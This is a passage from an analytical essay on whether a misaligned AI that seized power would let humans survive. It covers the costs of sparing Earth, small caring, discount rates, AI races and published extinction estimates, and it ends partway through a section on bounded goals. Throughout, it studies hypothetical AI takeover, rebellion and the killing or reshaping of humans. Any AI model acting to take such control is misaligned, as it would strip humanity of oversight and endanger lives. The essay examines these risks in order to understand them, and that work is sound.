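In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) examine how much of AI systems' error is consistent, like that of a model that follows its grader more and more closely, and how much is erratic. They divide a model's error into bias, the error in its typical answer, and variance, the scatter of its answers around that typical answer. Suppose the correct answer is 0. A model that always answers 10 has an average squared error of 100, all of it bias. A model that answers 10 half the time and −10 the other half has the same average squared error, all of it variance. They call the share of error due to variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

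Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software problems and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Difficulty explains part of this, because hard questions take longer. But when the researchers divided a model's attempts at the same question into longer and shorter ones, the longer attempts were still more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

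Among the Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters, larger models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they were at least as incoherent as smaller ones, although that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

This counts against the idea that greater capability automatically produces a single-minded maximizer. But error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If squared bias falls from 80 to 10 and variance from 20 to 15, total error drops by three-quarters, yet incoherence rises from 20% to 60%. The measure also counts only departures from a correct answer, so it can't detect the motive of a reward-seeker that answers correctly because a grader rewards it.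 A model could therefore be erratic on hard problems and still consistently favour what its grader rewards, as both sets of results suggest.

For a Boltzmann optimizer, erratic behaviour corresponds to low optimization power, because at small k the system spreads its choices over many outcomes. On this reading, the models that Hägele and colleagues tested had little optimization power on long, difficult tasks, whatever their goals were. That offers some protection now, because a plan that would kill everyone would presumably be long and difficult. That protection will weaken as models improve, because tasks that are hard for one generation become easy for the next, and the larger models were more coherent than the smaller ones on easy tasks.

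Developers also have good commercial reasons to remove erratic errors. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts at a problem made the remaining errors more coherent, as expected, since averaging reduces random variation but not bias. If developers make AI systems reliable in this way, a larger share of the remaining failures will be consistent.

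## What would it cost a very powerful AI to leave humans alive?

Suppose AI systems overcome the erratic failures that limit them today, and a misaligned AI gains effectively all power over what happens on Earth. Suppose also that this AI is indifferent to humans, so its goal gains nothing from their survival or their deaths. Whether they live then depends on the side effects of whatever else it does. To spare them, the AI would have to give up whatever it could not achieve without those side effects.

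### Why indifference could be fatal

Nate Soares co-wrote the earlier model in which an agent strips resources from a region it doesn't care about, and he makes a similar argument in physical terms in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). Living things contain energy that an AI could burn. If the AI captured the Sun's light instead, life on Earth would freeze. Soares argues that the AI would harvest the biosphere if this yielded more energy than it took, even though the rest of the solar system has far more energy, because it could harvest both. He compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the car arrived, and which survive because some people like having them around.

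The biosphere itself holds very little of the solar system's energy or matter. Soares recalls, without rechecking the figure, that burning a square metre of it gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) puts the biosphere's mass at 10^15 to 10^16 kg. If all of it burned like dry wood, it would release 2 × 10^22 to 2 × 10^23 joules, or roughly two to 20 days of sunlight over the Earth's surface. Soares's figure is therefore plausible, but the Sun emits that much energy in less than a thousandth of a second. The biosphere's mass is at most one part in 33 million of Mercury's.

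Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who replied to Soares in the comments, calls the energy in the biosphere negligible. He thinks the by-products of rapid industry are a more likely and more important cause of death than the loss of sunlight.

### Heat, land and water

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and a planet can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. To radiate more, it has to become hotter. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, model this with a simple energy balance. For Earth, their formula gives

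T = 288 · (1 + Q/238)^(1/4),

where T is the average surface temperature in kelvins, Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre, and 238 is the sunlight that Earth absorbs in the same units. Human energy use currently makes Q about 0.04, which is negligible. The table applies the formula to three thresholds that they take from earlier research.

| Warming | Possible effect | Energy use compared with today | Time at 15% growth a year | Time if use doubles yearly |
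|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | Global collapse of biodiversity | 500 times | 45 years | 9 years |
| 12°C | Heat makes large areas uninhabitable for humans | 1,000 times | 50 years | 10 years |
| 42°C | The planet starts to lose its water | 4,300 times | 60 years | 12 years |

The 15% rate is roughly how fast AI's electricity demand has grown in recent years, according to *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026). They calculate that if all energy use grew that fast, waste heat would heat the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years.

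These models leave out most of the climate's complexity. Warming of 12°C wouldn't necessarily kill everyone, since some people could live in cooler regions or cooled buildings, but an indifferent AI would have no reason to stop there. Solar panels on the ground would add less heat than fusion or fossil fuels, because most of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the planet anyway. But in Balbi and Lingam's model, covering the whole Earth with perfectly absorbing panels would still warm it by about 27°C.

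Solar panels also take up land. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a future in which robots do almost all the work and make up most of the market. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food on it, and factories release pollution that harms people but not machines. Humans protest, but they have lost their economic and political power. Within a few years, most of those still alive starve or die of other side effects, although nobody set out to kill them. The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows how people could die well before the planet became too hot.

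*To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, another web page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that an AI could boil off the oceans to cool its computers and turn parts of the Earth into space probes.

### How a swarm of collectors would darken the Earth

An AI that wanted a lot of resources would soon have reasons to build in space. Heat is a problem on Earth, and Earth has little fuel compared with the Sun. *The AI eats the sun and Earth's biosphere goes with it* calculates that fusing all the deuterium in the oceans would release about as much energy as the Sun emits in half a day.

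The usual proposal for capturing the Sun's energy is a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting it. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilization might build one by taking Mercury apart. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet. They use the power to mine material, make collectors and launch them, and each new collector supplies more power for mining. Even if each batch takes five years to process and put in orbit, Mercury would be gone in 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four.

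The finished collectors have a total area of about 42 quadrillion square kilometres, equal to that of a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance. Getting there from one square kilometre takes about 55 doublings, or one every seven months on average. At that pace, the swarm is only about 2.5% complete three years before the end. This explains the timetable in *The AI eats the sun*, which applies the model to sunlight on Earth:

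| Year of construction | Sunlight on Earth |
|---|---|
| Up to year 27 | Essentially unchanged |
| Year 28 | Down by a few percent |
| Last two to three years | Most of the loss |
| Year 31 | Almost no direct sunlight |

The post expects the Earth's surface to freeze within months after that, while the oceans would take centuries.

So the AI gives up nothing by leaving Earth its sunlight until near the end of the project, when it already has more than 100 billion times as much power as people use today. Damage from industry on Earth comes much earlier, while the AI is still building up its resources. A faster building cycle would shorten the timetable, but most of the dimming would still come at the end.

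The last row may overstate how much light would be blocked. According to *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), collectors in random orbits would often shade one another. If their total area equaled the sphere's, they would block only about 63% of the light, and blocking 95% would take three times that area.

The forecast of freezing also leaves out the swarm's own heat. Armstrong and Sandberg assume the collectors turn a third of the sunlight into useful work. The rest would become heat, and unless the AI directed it elsewhere, much of it would reach Earth as infrared radiation. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that this radiation could cook the planet. Plants can't use infrared for photosynthesis, so people would lose their main source of food whether the Earth froze or overheated.

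### The price of Earth's sunlight

Earth blocks sunlight like a disc of area πR², where R is its radius, 6,371 km. By the time sunlight has travelled the distance d to Earth, 149.6 million km, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The share that lands on Earth is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² = (6,371 / 299,200,000)² ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10,

or one part in 2.2 billion.

Yudkowsky uses this figure in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He compares it to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman with $170 billion, for $77. He argues that people can refuse a request even when it is tiny compared with their wealth, so the size of the solar system doesn't by itself protect anyone.

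This estimate assumes that the AI loses only the light that would have reached Earth. That would take careful engineering, because collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth does and would keep passing between Earth and the Sun. *The AI eats the sun* suggests that collectors could steer around a small moving gap, so the swarm would lose about 5 × 10^-10 of its area. Alternatively, the AI could leave a permanent empty band around the Sun, and the swarm would lose about 4 × 10^-5 of its area.

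Both figures treat the Sun as a point, but it is more than 100 times as wide as Earth. At Mercury's distance, the light bound for Earth passes through a disc about 860,000 km across. If the AI kept that disc clear, it would lose about one part in 73,000 (1.4 × 10^-5) of the Sun's output, or less if collectors farther out caught the light that passed through the gap but missed Earth. Collectors in ordinary orbits couldn't keep the band empty, because every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit or lies in it. They would have to steer, or turn edge-on as they passed.

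The AI could also let the Earth go dark and keep people alive by other means. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky estimates that eight billion people would need 800 gigawatts. That is about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. The estimate leaves out the energy lost in producing food and the energy needed for air, water and housing, but even if those multiplied the total by 1,000, it would be only about two parts in a trillion.

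Humans couldn't count on earning their sunlight through trade. Yudkowsky discusses the law of comparative advantage, which shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But the law doesn't imply that humans would use sunlight to make more of what the AI values than the AI could make itself. If they made less, the AI would do better to take the light.

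### The price of delay

An AI that spread beyond the solar system would have far more than one star to use. Armstrong and Sandberg count about 250 billion stars in our galaxy alone, so even with the wasteful version of the gap, the AI would lose much less than a trillionth of the galaxy's light. Its main loss from sparing humans would probably be time.

Delay matters because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) that a civilization loses about one part in five billion of what it could eventually reach for each year it delays, or about one part in 60 billion for each month. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach about four billion galaxies, so a year's delay would lose roughly one galaxy.

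Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI down by "more like a month than a year". He estimates the total gain from killing humans at between a trillionth and a billionth of the AI's resources. At Ord's rate, that range corresponds to a delay of between two days and five years.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reached similar figures in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks that keeping humans physically alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He also distinguishes between ways of sparing people. An AI might boil the oceans while keeping humans in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as "uploads" on computers.

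| What the AI would provide | Estimated price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A livable Earth | Probably under a billionth of all resources | Greenblatt |
| Survival for physical humans, perhaps in shelters | Less than a livable Earth | Greenblatt |
| Survival as uploads only | About a trillionth of all resources, or less | Greenblatt |
| Human survival in general | A billionth to a trillionth of all resources | Christiano |
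| Earth's present sunlight | At least 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output | Yudkowsky |
| Energy for eight billion human bodies | 2 × 10^-15 of the Sun's output | Yudkowsky |

Greenblatt counts uploads as survivors if they agreed to the procedure or would accept it on reflection. Uploading people would take the AI the fewest resources, but anyone who regards an upload as a mere copy would call that outcome extinction.

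Ord's rate comes from cosmology, but the one-month delay is a guess. Neither Christiano nor Greenblatt derives it from a model of how quickly an AI's industry would grow or how soon it could leave Earth, and Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. Still, the guess would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion for a patient AI, which would lose only about one part in 50 million even if the delay were a century.

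### Impatience

That conclusion depends heavily on how patient the AI is. An AI is impatient if it values the same outcome less the later it arrives. Christiano and Greenblatt both give impatience as a reason an AI might not spare humans, even though sparing them would take very few resources. The table shows how much value an AI would lose from a month's delay at various discount rates.

| Loss of value per year of waiting | Cost of a month's delay |
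|---|---|
| None, apart from lost galaxies | 1 part in 60 billion |
| 0.0012% | 1 part in a million |
| 1% | 1 part in 1,200 |
| 50% | 1 part in 18 |

A discount rate of 1% a year, which most human investors would consider low, makes the loss from the delay about 50 million times larger. This is because discounting reduces the value of everything the AI will ever get, whereas the expansion of the universe removes only the farthest galaxies.

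An impatient AI might sacrifice less by moving people into shelters than by slowing its industry for their sake, so impatience increases the sacrifice needed to keep Earth livable more than the sacrifice needed just to keep people alive. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs would be less interested in taking over, especially if much of the value would be gone by the time they succeeded, and more willing to make deals with humans.

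### Races between AIs

When AIs compete, even a patient one can lose a lot from a short delay. Christiano points out that moving a couple of days faster hardly changes how much AIs can get in total, but can give one of them a much larger share. He considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, partly because the AIs might have to develop quickly or seize resources from humans to win.

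Suppose two AIs start with equal industries that double every week. If one pauses for two days to protect humans and its rival doesn't, its share falls from 50% to 45%. If it pauses for a month, its share falls to about 5%. If the industries instead doubled every seven months, the average pace in Armstrong and Sandberg's model, a month's pause would still leave it with more than 47%. The loss from a pause of a given length therefore rises steeply with the speed of growth. Without a race, Christiano expects faster progress to reduce the loss, because he thinks very rapid technological progress would shorten the delay from a month to days or even hours.

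If both AIs paused for a month, their shares would stay the same, and each would again lose about one part in 60 billion of its resources. Greenblatt therefore considers a race dangerous only if the AIs can't coordinate and protecting humans would take a substantial fraction of any one AI's resources. Soares doubts there would be long fights over resources, because he expects one AI to quickly gain a decisive advantage.

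A race can also happen without fighting. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, a landowner who kept growing food would earn less than neighbours who switched to solar panels. Each owner would face that loss even if feeding everyone would cost the machine economy as a whole almost nothing.

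## How much would an AI's goal have to value humans for them to survive?

An AI that is indifferent to humans would let them die to gain a billionth more resources, because sparing them would not advance its goal. Small caring, a willingness to give up a tiny share of resources, such as a billionth, so that humans live, could change that. Christiano regards the chance that AIs would have it as the crux of the disagreement about whether people would survive an AI takeover.

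### The case that a little is enough

In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano estimates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, which makes a billionth about $100,000. He argues that most human societies would spend far more than $100 a year on many minor concerns, such as preserving the environment, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If an AI had a similar range of minor concerns, human survival would only need to be one of them.

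He gives several reasons to expect this. Humans are the only intelligent minds we have been able to study closely, and they care a little about creatures too weak to bargain with them. Training puts almost no pressure on an AI to lose a trace of kindness as small as one part in a trillion. And the messier an AI's motives are, the more likely it is that one of them favours people. Suppose an AI has 1,000 minor preferences, each with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of favouring human survival. The chance that at least one does is 63%, and with 10,000 such preferences it is above 99.9%. These figures depend heavily on independence, because preferences that come from the same training process might all fail to favour human survival for the same reason.

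Yudkowsky thinks human kindness depends on many accidents of evolution, such as the need to trade favours in small groups, which AI training wouldn't repeat. Christiano replies that a long list of separate causes makes kindness look less like a fluke. But he accepts that evolution shaped human motives before humans were very intelligent, whereas developers keep training an AI after it becomes intelligent, and that this training could remove kindness wherever it lowers the AI's score.

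Soares is much more pessimistic. He thinks making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. If so, most AIs that take over won't care about humans at all.

Sparing humans would take only a small share of an AI's resources, so a slight dislike of them also matters more. Christiano notes that even a tiny preference in either direction would outweigh what the AI gains by taking a few more resources. An AI that slightly preferred a world without people would have a reason to kill them even if it had no use for anything they owned.

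### Slight preferences and slight shares

One reader of Greenblatt's notes on AI takeover objected that someone can care slightly about something and still spend none of their resources on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents will buy only peaches if the two cost the same, rather than filling 1% of the pantry with apples. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued a preserved Earth a little and a galaxy a lot would choose the galaxy every time, even if it already had billions of galaxies. The reader thought that small caring would lead to small spending only if the AI valued each additional galaxy less than the one before, or if it valued variety.

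Greenblatt replied that he wasn't assuming either of these. By small caring he meant a motive strong enough to make the AI give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources, even after it learned how much it had and what that share could achieve. He called the peach-buyer's attitude to apples a slight preference, which he distinguished from small caring. He agreed that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter wouldn't keep humans alive just because they were using some of that matter at the start. But he argued that people often care about more than the final arrangement, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy.

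Under this definition, an AI that cared about humans even a little would almost automatically care enough for them to survive, so the doubt is whether AIs would care in this sense. The reader thought the definition described people well but fit AIs trained by reinforcement learning poorly.

Another commenter, responding to the notes at Redwood Research, gave an example that shows how large the gap can be. Suppose an AI loses one point for every person it kills and gains 1,000 points from every star it uses. It would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people, so it would leave them the Sun. The commenter thought such an AI would also slow its expansion to keep people alive, but by the estimates in the previous section, it would refuse to wait even a month. Each year of delay loses roughly one galaxy, and ours has about 250 billion stars, so the AI would lose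 eight million stars in about 17 minutes.

### How returns to resources change the answer

In a simple model, meant as an illustration and not an estimate, an AI has B units of resources, and humans need one of them to stay alive. The AI can make m paperclips from each unit it uses. Its score is the number of paperclips it makes, plus w if humans live. It therefore compares m·B, its score if it uses every unit, with m·(B − 1) + w, its score if it leaves one for humans.

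Its choice depends on how its score rises with the number of paperclips:

- With a linear goal, every paperclip adds one point. Killing humans gains m points, so they live only if w is more than m, whatever the size of the budget.
- With a logarithmic goal, the score rises by one point each time the number of paperclips doubles. Killing humans gains log₂(m·B) − log₂(m·(B − 1)), which simplifies to log₂(B/(B − 1)). The m cancels out, and the gain shrinks as the budget grows.
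- With a satiable goal, paperclips add one point each up to a limit, here 5,000, and nothing after that. Once the AI can reach the limit without the humans' unit, any w above zero is enough.

The table shows how large w must be for humans to live if each unit makes 10 paperclips.

| Goal | 20 units | 1,000 units | 1 million units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | More than 10 | More than 10 | More than 10 |
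| Logarithmic | More than 0.074 | More than 0.0014 | More than 0.0000014 |
| Satiable at 5,000 paperclips | More than 10 | Anything above 0 | Anything above 0 |

Only comparisons along a row mean anything, because the three goals don't share a common scale.

An AI with the logarithmic goal and w = 0.01 kills humans when it has 20 units and spares them when it has 1,000. This goal therefore enters the survivable region as the AI gains power.

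With the linear goal, a bigger budget doesn't change whether humans survive, but better technology can. Suppose w is 5. If the AI can make only 4 paperclips from a unit, it leaves humans alone, but once it learns to make 10, it kills them. Humans could survive this goal only until the AI became more powerful. Better technology doesn't change the logarithmic AI's choice, because m cancels out.

In the model, an AI loses a fixed amount by sparing humans. If the main loss is from delay, it is closer to a fixed share of everything the AI could ever reach, about one part in 60 billion for a month's delay. For a linear goal, the w needed for humans to survive then grows in proportion to the AI's reach, so an AI that spared people when it could reach one galaxy might kill them once it could reach a billion. For a logarithmic goal, the threshold would stay at about 2.4 × 10^-11 however far the AI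 could reach. A satiable AI that had all it wanted would still spare humans for any w above zero, as long as they posed no threat to what it had.

Greenblatt's definition of small caring in effect lets w, the weight an AI gives to human survival, grow with the AI's budget. A linear AI that would always give up a billionth of its resources for humans would accept a month's delay for them, however large its budget, because the delay would lose it only about a sixtieth of that billionth. So the dispute about peaches and apples is over whether w stays fixed or grows as the AI gets richer.

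The AI in this model always picks the option with the higher score, but a weaker one might spare humans by accident. Suppose killing them scores 1.0 and sparing them scores 0.9. A Boltzmann optimizer would spare them 48% of the time at power k = 1, 27% at k = 10 and 0.005% at k = 100. The reader who raised the peach example made a related point about long plans, which give the AI many chances to change its mind. If sparing humans required choosing the lower-scoring option ten times in a row, an optimizer at k = 10 would do so about once in 500,000 attempts. If the two scores were swapped, greater power would make survival more likely.

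### What kind of returns would real AIs have?

Developers might be able to reduce how much an AI's goal would have to value humans. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs so that each extra dollar or unit of computing power matters less to them than the last. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. One suggested scoring rule is 1 − e^(−0.01·x), where x is the AI's wealth in dollars. The score can never exceed 1, so an AI that already had $2,000 could gain only about two billionths of a point by taking everything else in the universe. If it gave human survival even slightly more weight than that, it would have no reason to kill people for their resources.

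The proposal is mainly meant to make deals possible before a takeover. An AI with this scoring rule would prefer a 51% chance of being paid $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe, so people could pay it not to rebel. *Risk-Averse AIs* acknowledges that this stops working once an AI is almost certain that a rebellion would succeed. It also describes how diminishing returns could be fatal, since an AI that valued only human welfare and was very averse to risk might try to drive humanity extinct to guard against a tiny chance of an even worse fate.

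Some evidence about how current models value resources comes from *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, in which Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a guaranteed number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens. GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth about 7.6 tokens. GPT-5.6 treated it as worth about 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral in this test. In a wider set of choices involving money, computer chips and other goods, many of the newest models seemed to value goods in proportion to their amount, as an AI with a linear goal would. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Opus 5.5 was extremely cautious and often refused.

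This is weak evidence that powerful AIs would have linear goals. Mikaelson and colleagues didn't separate a model's attitude to risk from how quickly extra units of a good lose value for it, and they warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own. The stakes were also very small, and an AI that looks linear over 20 tokens can still have sharply diminishing returns over galaxies. *Risk-Averse AIs* describes an AI that is almost indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing, but would prefer a 51% chance of about $4 million to a 50% chance of controlling the universe.

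Caution learned at low stakes may carry over to high stakes. *Risk-Averse AIs* reports early experiments in which language models trained to be cautious in small gambles kept much of that caution, though not all, in hypothetical choices with astronomical stakes. Nobody can safely test whether an AI would stay cautious if it had a real opportunity to take over.

### When the AI values something like humans

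So far, w has been a reward for keeping humans alive. An AI that became vaguely fond of people during training might value something slightly different, in which case extremal Goodhart applies again. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* argued that caring about "something about humans" could coincide with keeping people alive and well at low levels of intelligence, but would no longer do so at very high ones.

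Suppose an AI gives 100 points to a world with humans as they are, 110 to a world with calmer and more agreeable replicas, and 0 to a world with neither. While it can't make replicas, it protects the humans. Once it can, it replaces them if both populations take the same resources to maintain. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 wouldn't change that choice. Caring more about both populations doesn't save the humans, because the AI already cares enough to spend resources on one of them and prefers the replicas.

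Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but he doesn't count an "optimized" replica of humans as survival. He compares such an AI to people who want to preserve nature. Given enough power, they might also remove the suffering of wild animals and change the rest to their taste, and the result wouldn't be the nature they set out to preserve.

Yudkowsky and Soares address this question in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a web page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI with all human values at a low weight might eventually do right by people, once it had satisfied its other desires. An AI with only some human values might not, because those few would interact with all its strange preferences. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably also want to edit them, just as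 conservationists might edit nature to remove mosquitoes that kill children.

Even a preference for "free people getting what they want" could go wrong in many ways. Yudkowsky and Soares's examples are meant to show that few kinds of caring lead to a wonderful future, which is a much higher bar than survival. Judged by survival alone, they come out quite differently from one another:

| What the AI does | Do humans survive? |
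|---|---|
| Grants anyone's wishes without safeguards | No, once somebody wishes for humanity's destruction |
| Keeps people apart and grants each of them limited wishes | Yes, though most ruin their minds or lives |
| Holds humanity to the values of the 2020s forever | Yes |
| Steers human development towards its own odd preferences | Perhaps, depending on how much people change |
| Counts almost all living things equally and builds a paradise for nematode worms | Probably not, unless there is also room for people |
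| Scans everyone's brain and runs the copies in a simulation | Only if uploads count |

So the objection is stronger against the hope of a good future than against the hope of survival. Several of these futures are bleak, but they contain living people. *If Anyone Builds It* presents them as illustrations, not predictions, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that AIs wouldn't start down this path. They also think picking up stray preferences from one's surroundings is probably a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure and tribal ancestry.

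### Respect for people who already exist

Christiano and Greenblatt expect the AI to give some weight to what existing people want, rather than to admire humans as a type of object it could improve. Christiano says that humans treat cows a little like this. People care slightly about whether actual cows get what they want, and not only about whether the world contains attractive cow-shaped things.

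Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, describes such a motive as respect for the boundaries of beings that matter morally. An AI with this motive would leave humans alone because they already exist, but the motive wouldn't lead it to create humans if there were none. The same respect would apply equally to a species of octopus people. Nesov thinks AIs with messy values, shaped by training on human culture, are likely to acquire this motive, and that they wouldn't willingly build a more single-minded successor that ignored those boundaries.

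This kind of preference removes the AI's incentive to replace people with replicas. In the example above, the AI could gain 10 points by replacing people because its score depended only on what the world contained at the end. If the score depends instead on what happens to the people who were there at the start, the AI gains nothing by replacing them with better ones, however powerful it becomes at building replicas.

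Soares doubts that respect for preferences is precise enough to work. A baby has preferences, but satisfying them in the wrong way could prevent it from growing up. Adults want inconsistent things, and might approve each step in a series of changes whose end result they would have rejected at the outset. Oliver Habryka, another participant in the debate, expects the idea of respecting weaker agents to break down under extreme optimization, much as the idea of a single continuous self might break down if people could copy themselves and edit their memories.

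Christiano replies that ordinary kindness includes trying something else when creatures strongly dislike the way you're trying to help them. An AI that doubted its understanding of humans could also just leave them alone. This answers much of Soares's objection as far as survival is concerned, since almost everyone would object to being killed, and an AI wouldn't need a full theory of human welfare to know that.

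Leaving people alone would still take effort. The AI's factories could ruin the climate without anyone intending harm, so its respect for people would have to cover side effects as well as deliberate acts. That respect would also have to last as the AI revised its own goals. Humans show that an intelligent mind can have this kind of respect, but they haven't had the power to replace other species with improved versions, so they give us little evidence of whether it would last in an AI that did.

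The exchange made Soares somewhat more open to the possibility that a misaligned AI would keep existing people alive but warp them in some direction it preferred. Whether that counts as survival depends on how much of a person the change leaves intact.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt uses these considerations to make rough estimates. If misaligned AIs take over, he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25% and expects about half of all living people to die on average.

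He defines extinction as everyone being dead within 300 years because of the takeover. He counts people as dead if the AI changes them into someone extremely different without their informed consent, so a world of heavily edited humans could count as extinction. People who willingly upload their minds still count as survivors.

Greenblatt estimates an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least some small motivation to keep humans alive, and about an 80% chance that this motivation would be enough if they had it, which gives roughly 70% overall. It might not be enough if the AIs were too impatient, were caught in a race with one another, or never acted on it. Human organizations are very bad at carrying out tiny priorities that need few resources but are unrelated to their main work, and he considers it possible, though unlikely, that AIs would be too.

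Two further considerations make him slightly more optimistic. There is perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs would care a lot, meaning more than one part in a thousand, which would probably overcome most of these obstacles. Some AIs also might not want rapid industrial growth. He then adds the other ways that people could die:

| Cause of death after a takeover | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
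| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including extinction |
| AIs that want to kill people or change them drastically | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including extinction |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average |

The figures for the takeover itself assume that industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction. The final 50% is an average across possible outcomes, not a prediction that half of humanity would die. About 25 points of it come from a roughly 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die on average, which adds roughly another 25 points.

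Caring slightly about humans does little to prevent deaths during the takeover, because killing people might greatly improve the AIs' chances of winning. More power could reduce these deaths, since a much stronger AI could leave people alive at little risk, while a weaker one might have to kill many to be sure of success. Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced AI civilization could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to far below one in a billion using far less than a trillionth of its resources.

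The estimate depends most on the 85%. In the comments, Greenblatt put the chance that AIs would themselves be slightly kind at roughly 50%. The rest of the 85% came from trade with distant or alien civilizations that would want humans kept alive. Without trade, the chance that AIs care a little and that this is enough falls from 70% to about 40%. The commenter who gave the example of the stars put the chance of even a little caring at no more than 10–15%, which would lower the figure to around 10%.

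Estimates of these probabilities also change easily. One commenter on Soares's post put the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people at 50%, lowered it to about a third after further thought, and later suggested 20%.

### Levin's more divided forecast

John Clark Levin, responding to Greenblatt in 2026, expects the outcome to be closer to all or nothing. He gives four main reasons:

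- People wouldn't wait passively while the oceans boiled. They would fight, and either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them.
- Armies, hospitals and power grids hold deaths down until they fail, and then deaths rise very suddenly.
- Only a narrow range of AI abilities and intentions would kill about half of humanity. Levin compares this to airliner accidents: most kill nobody, and about half of those with any deaths kill everyone on board.
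- AIs may behave irrationally, so a calculation that sparing humans would take only a tiny share of resources might not guide what they do.

The first reason applies best to an AI that is strong enough to defeat humans but not strong enough to ignore their resistance. If Christiano is right about how little it would take to make humans harmless, a much more powerful AI wouldn't need to exterminate them. The fourth reason challenges the case for small caring more directly, because that case relies on the AI acting sensibly on a very minor motive.

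Levin's forecast covers all futures with superintelligent AI, including those without a takeover:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny fraction of humans kept in zoo-like conditions | 29% |
| AI kills more than 1% but less than 99% of people | 8% |
| AI kills less than 1% of people | 63% |

He adds that a takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation, compared with Greenblatt's 50%. He doesn't show the calculation, but the figure fits if takeovers make up exactly the first two rows and about half of people die in the second. Under those assumptions, nearly everyone dies in 29 of every 37 takeovers, and about half of people die in the other eight.

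On that reading, Levin's figure leaves out takeovers in which hardly anyone dies, while Greenblatt's includes them. If 20 of the 63 percentage points in the last row were takeovers of this kind, Levin's expected deaths given a takeover would fall from 89% to about 58%. Part of the gap between the two forecasts may therefore come from different definitions of takeover.

The extinction figures aren't directly comparable either. Greenblatt's 25% is the chance of extinction if a takeover happens. If the chance of a takeover were 37%, as this reading of Levin implies, Greenblatt's figure would give about a 9% chance of extinction overall. Levin's 29% is much higher, but it includes futures in which a few humans remain alive in captivity, and he doesn't say how much of the 29% those futures account for.

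## Would bounded or restrained goals stay tolerant under strong optimization?

Once a satiable AI has all it wants, even slight concern for humans would lead it to spare them, as long as they did not threaten what it had. That condition is hard to meet because an AI can rarely be certain that nobody will interfere. Designers could also restrain an AI by limiting how it chooses its actions, stopping it when results get worse, or giving it rules and values instead of a quantity to maximize.

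### Bounded targets

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, imagines an AI that makes widgets. It could make 15 with an efficient factory, 10,000 by dominating the world's widget industry, or 10^60 by taking over the world and turning the universe into widgets. An AI told to make as many as possible would choose the last option, but one told to make exactly 15 seems to have no reason to do more than run the factory well.

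Armstrong argues that it does have a reason, because production is never fully predictable. Suppose the AI's score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets. The expected score is then

−[variance of v + (average of v − 15)²].

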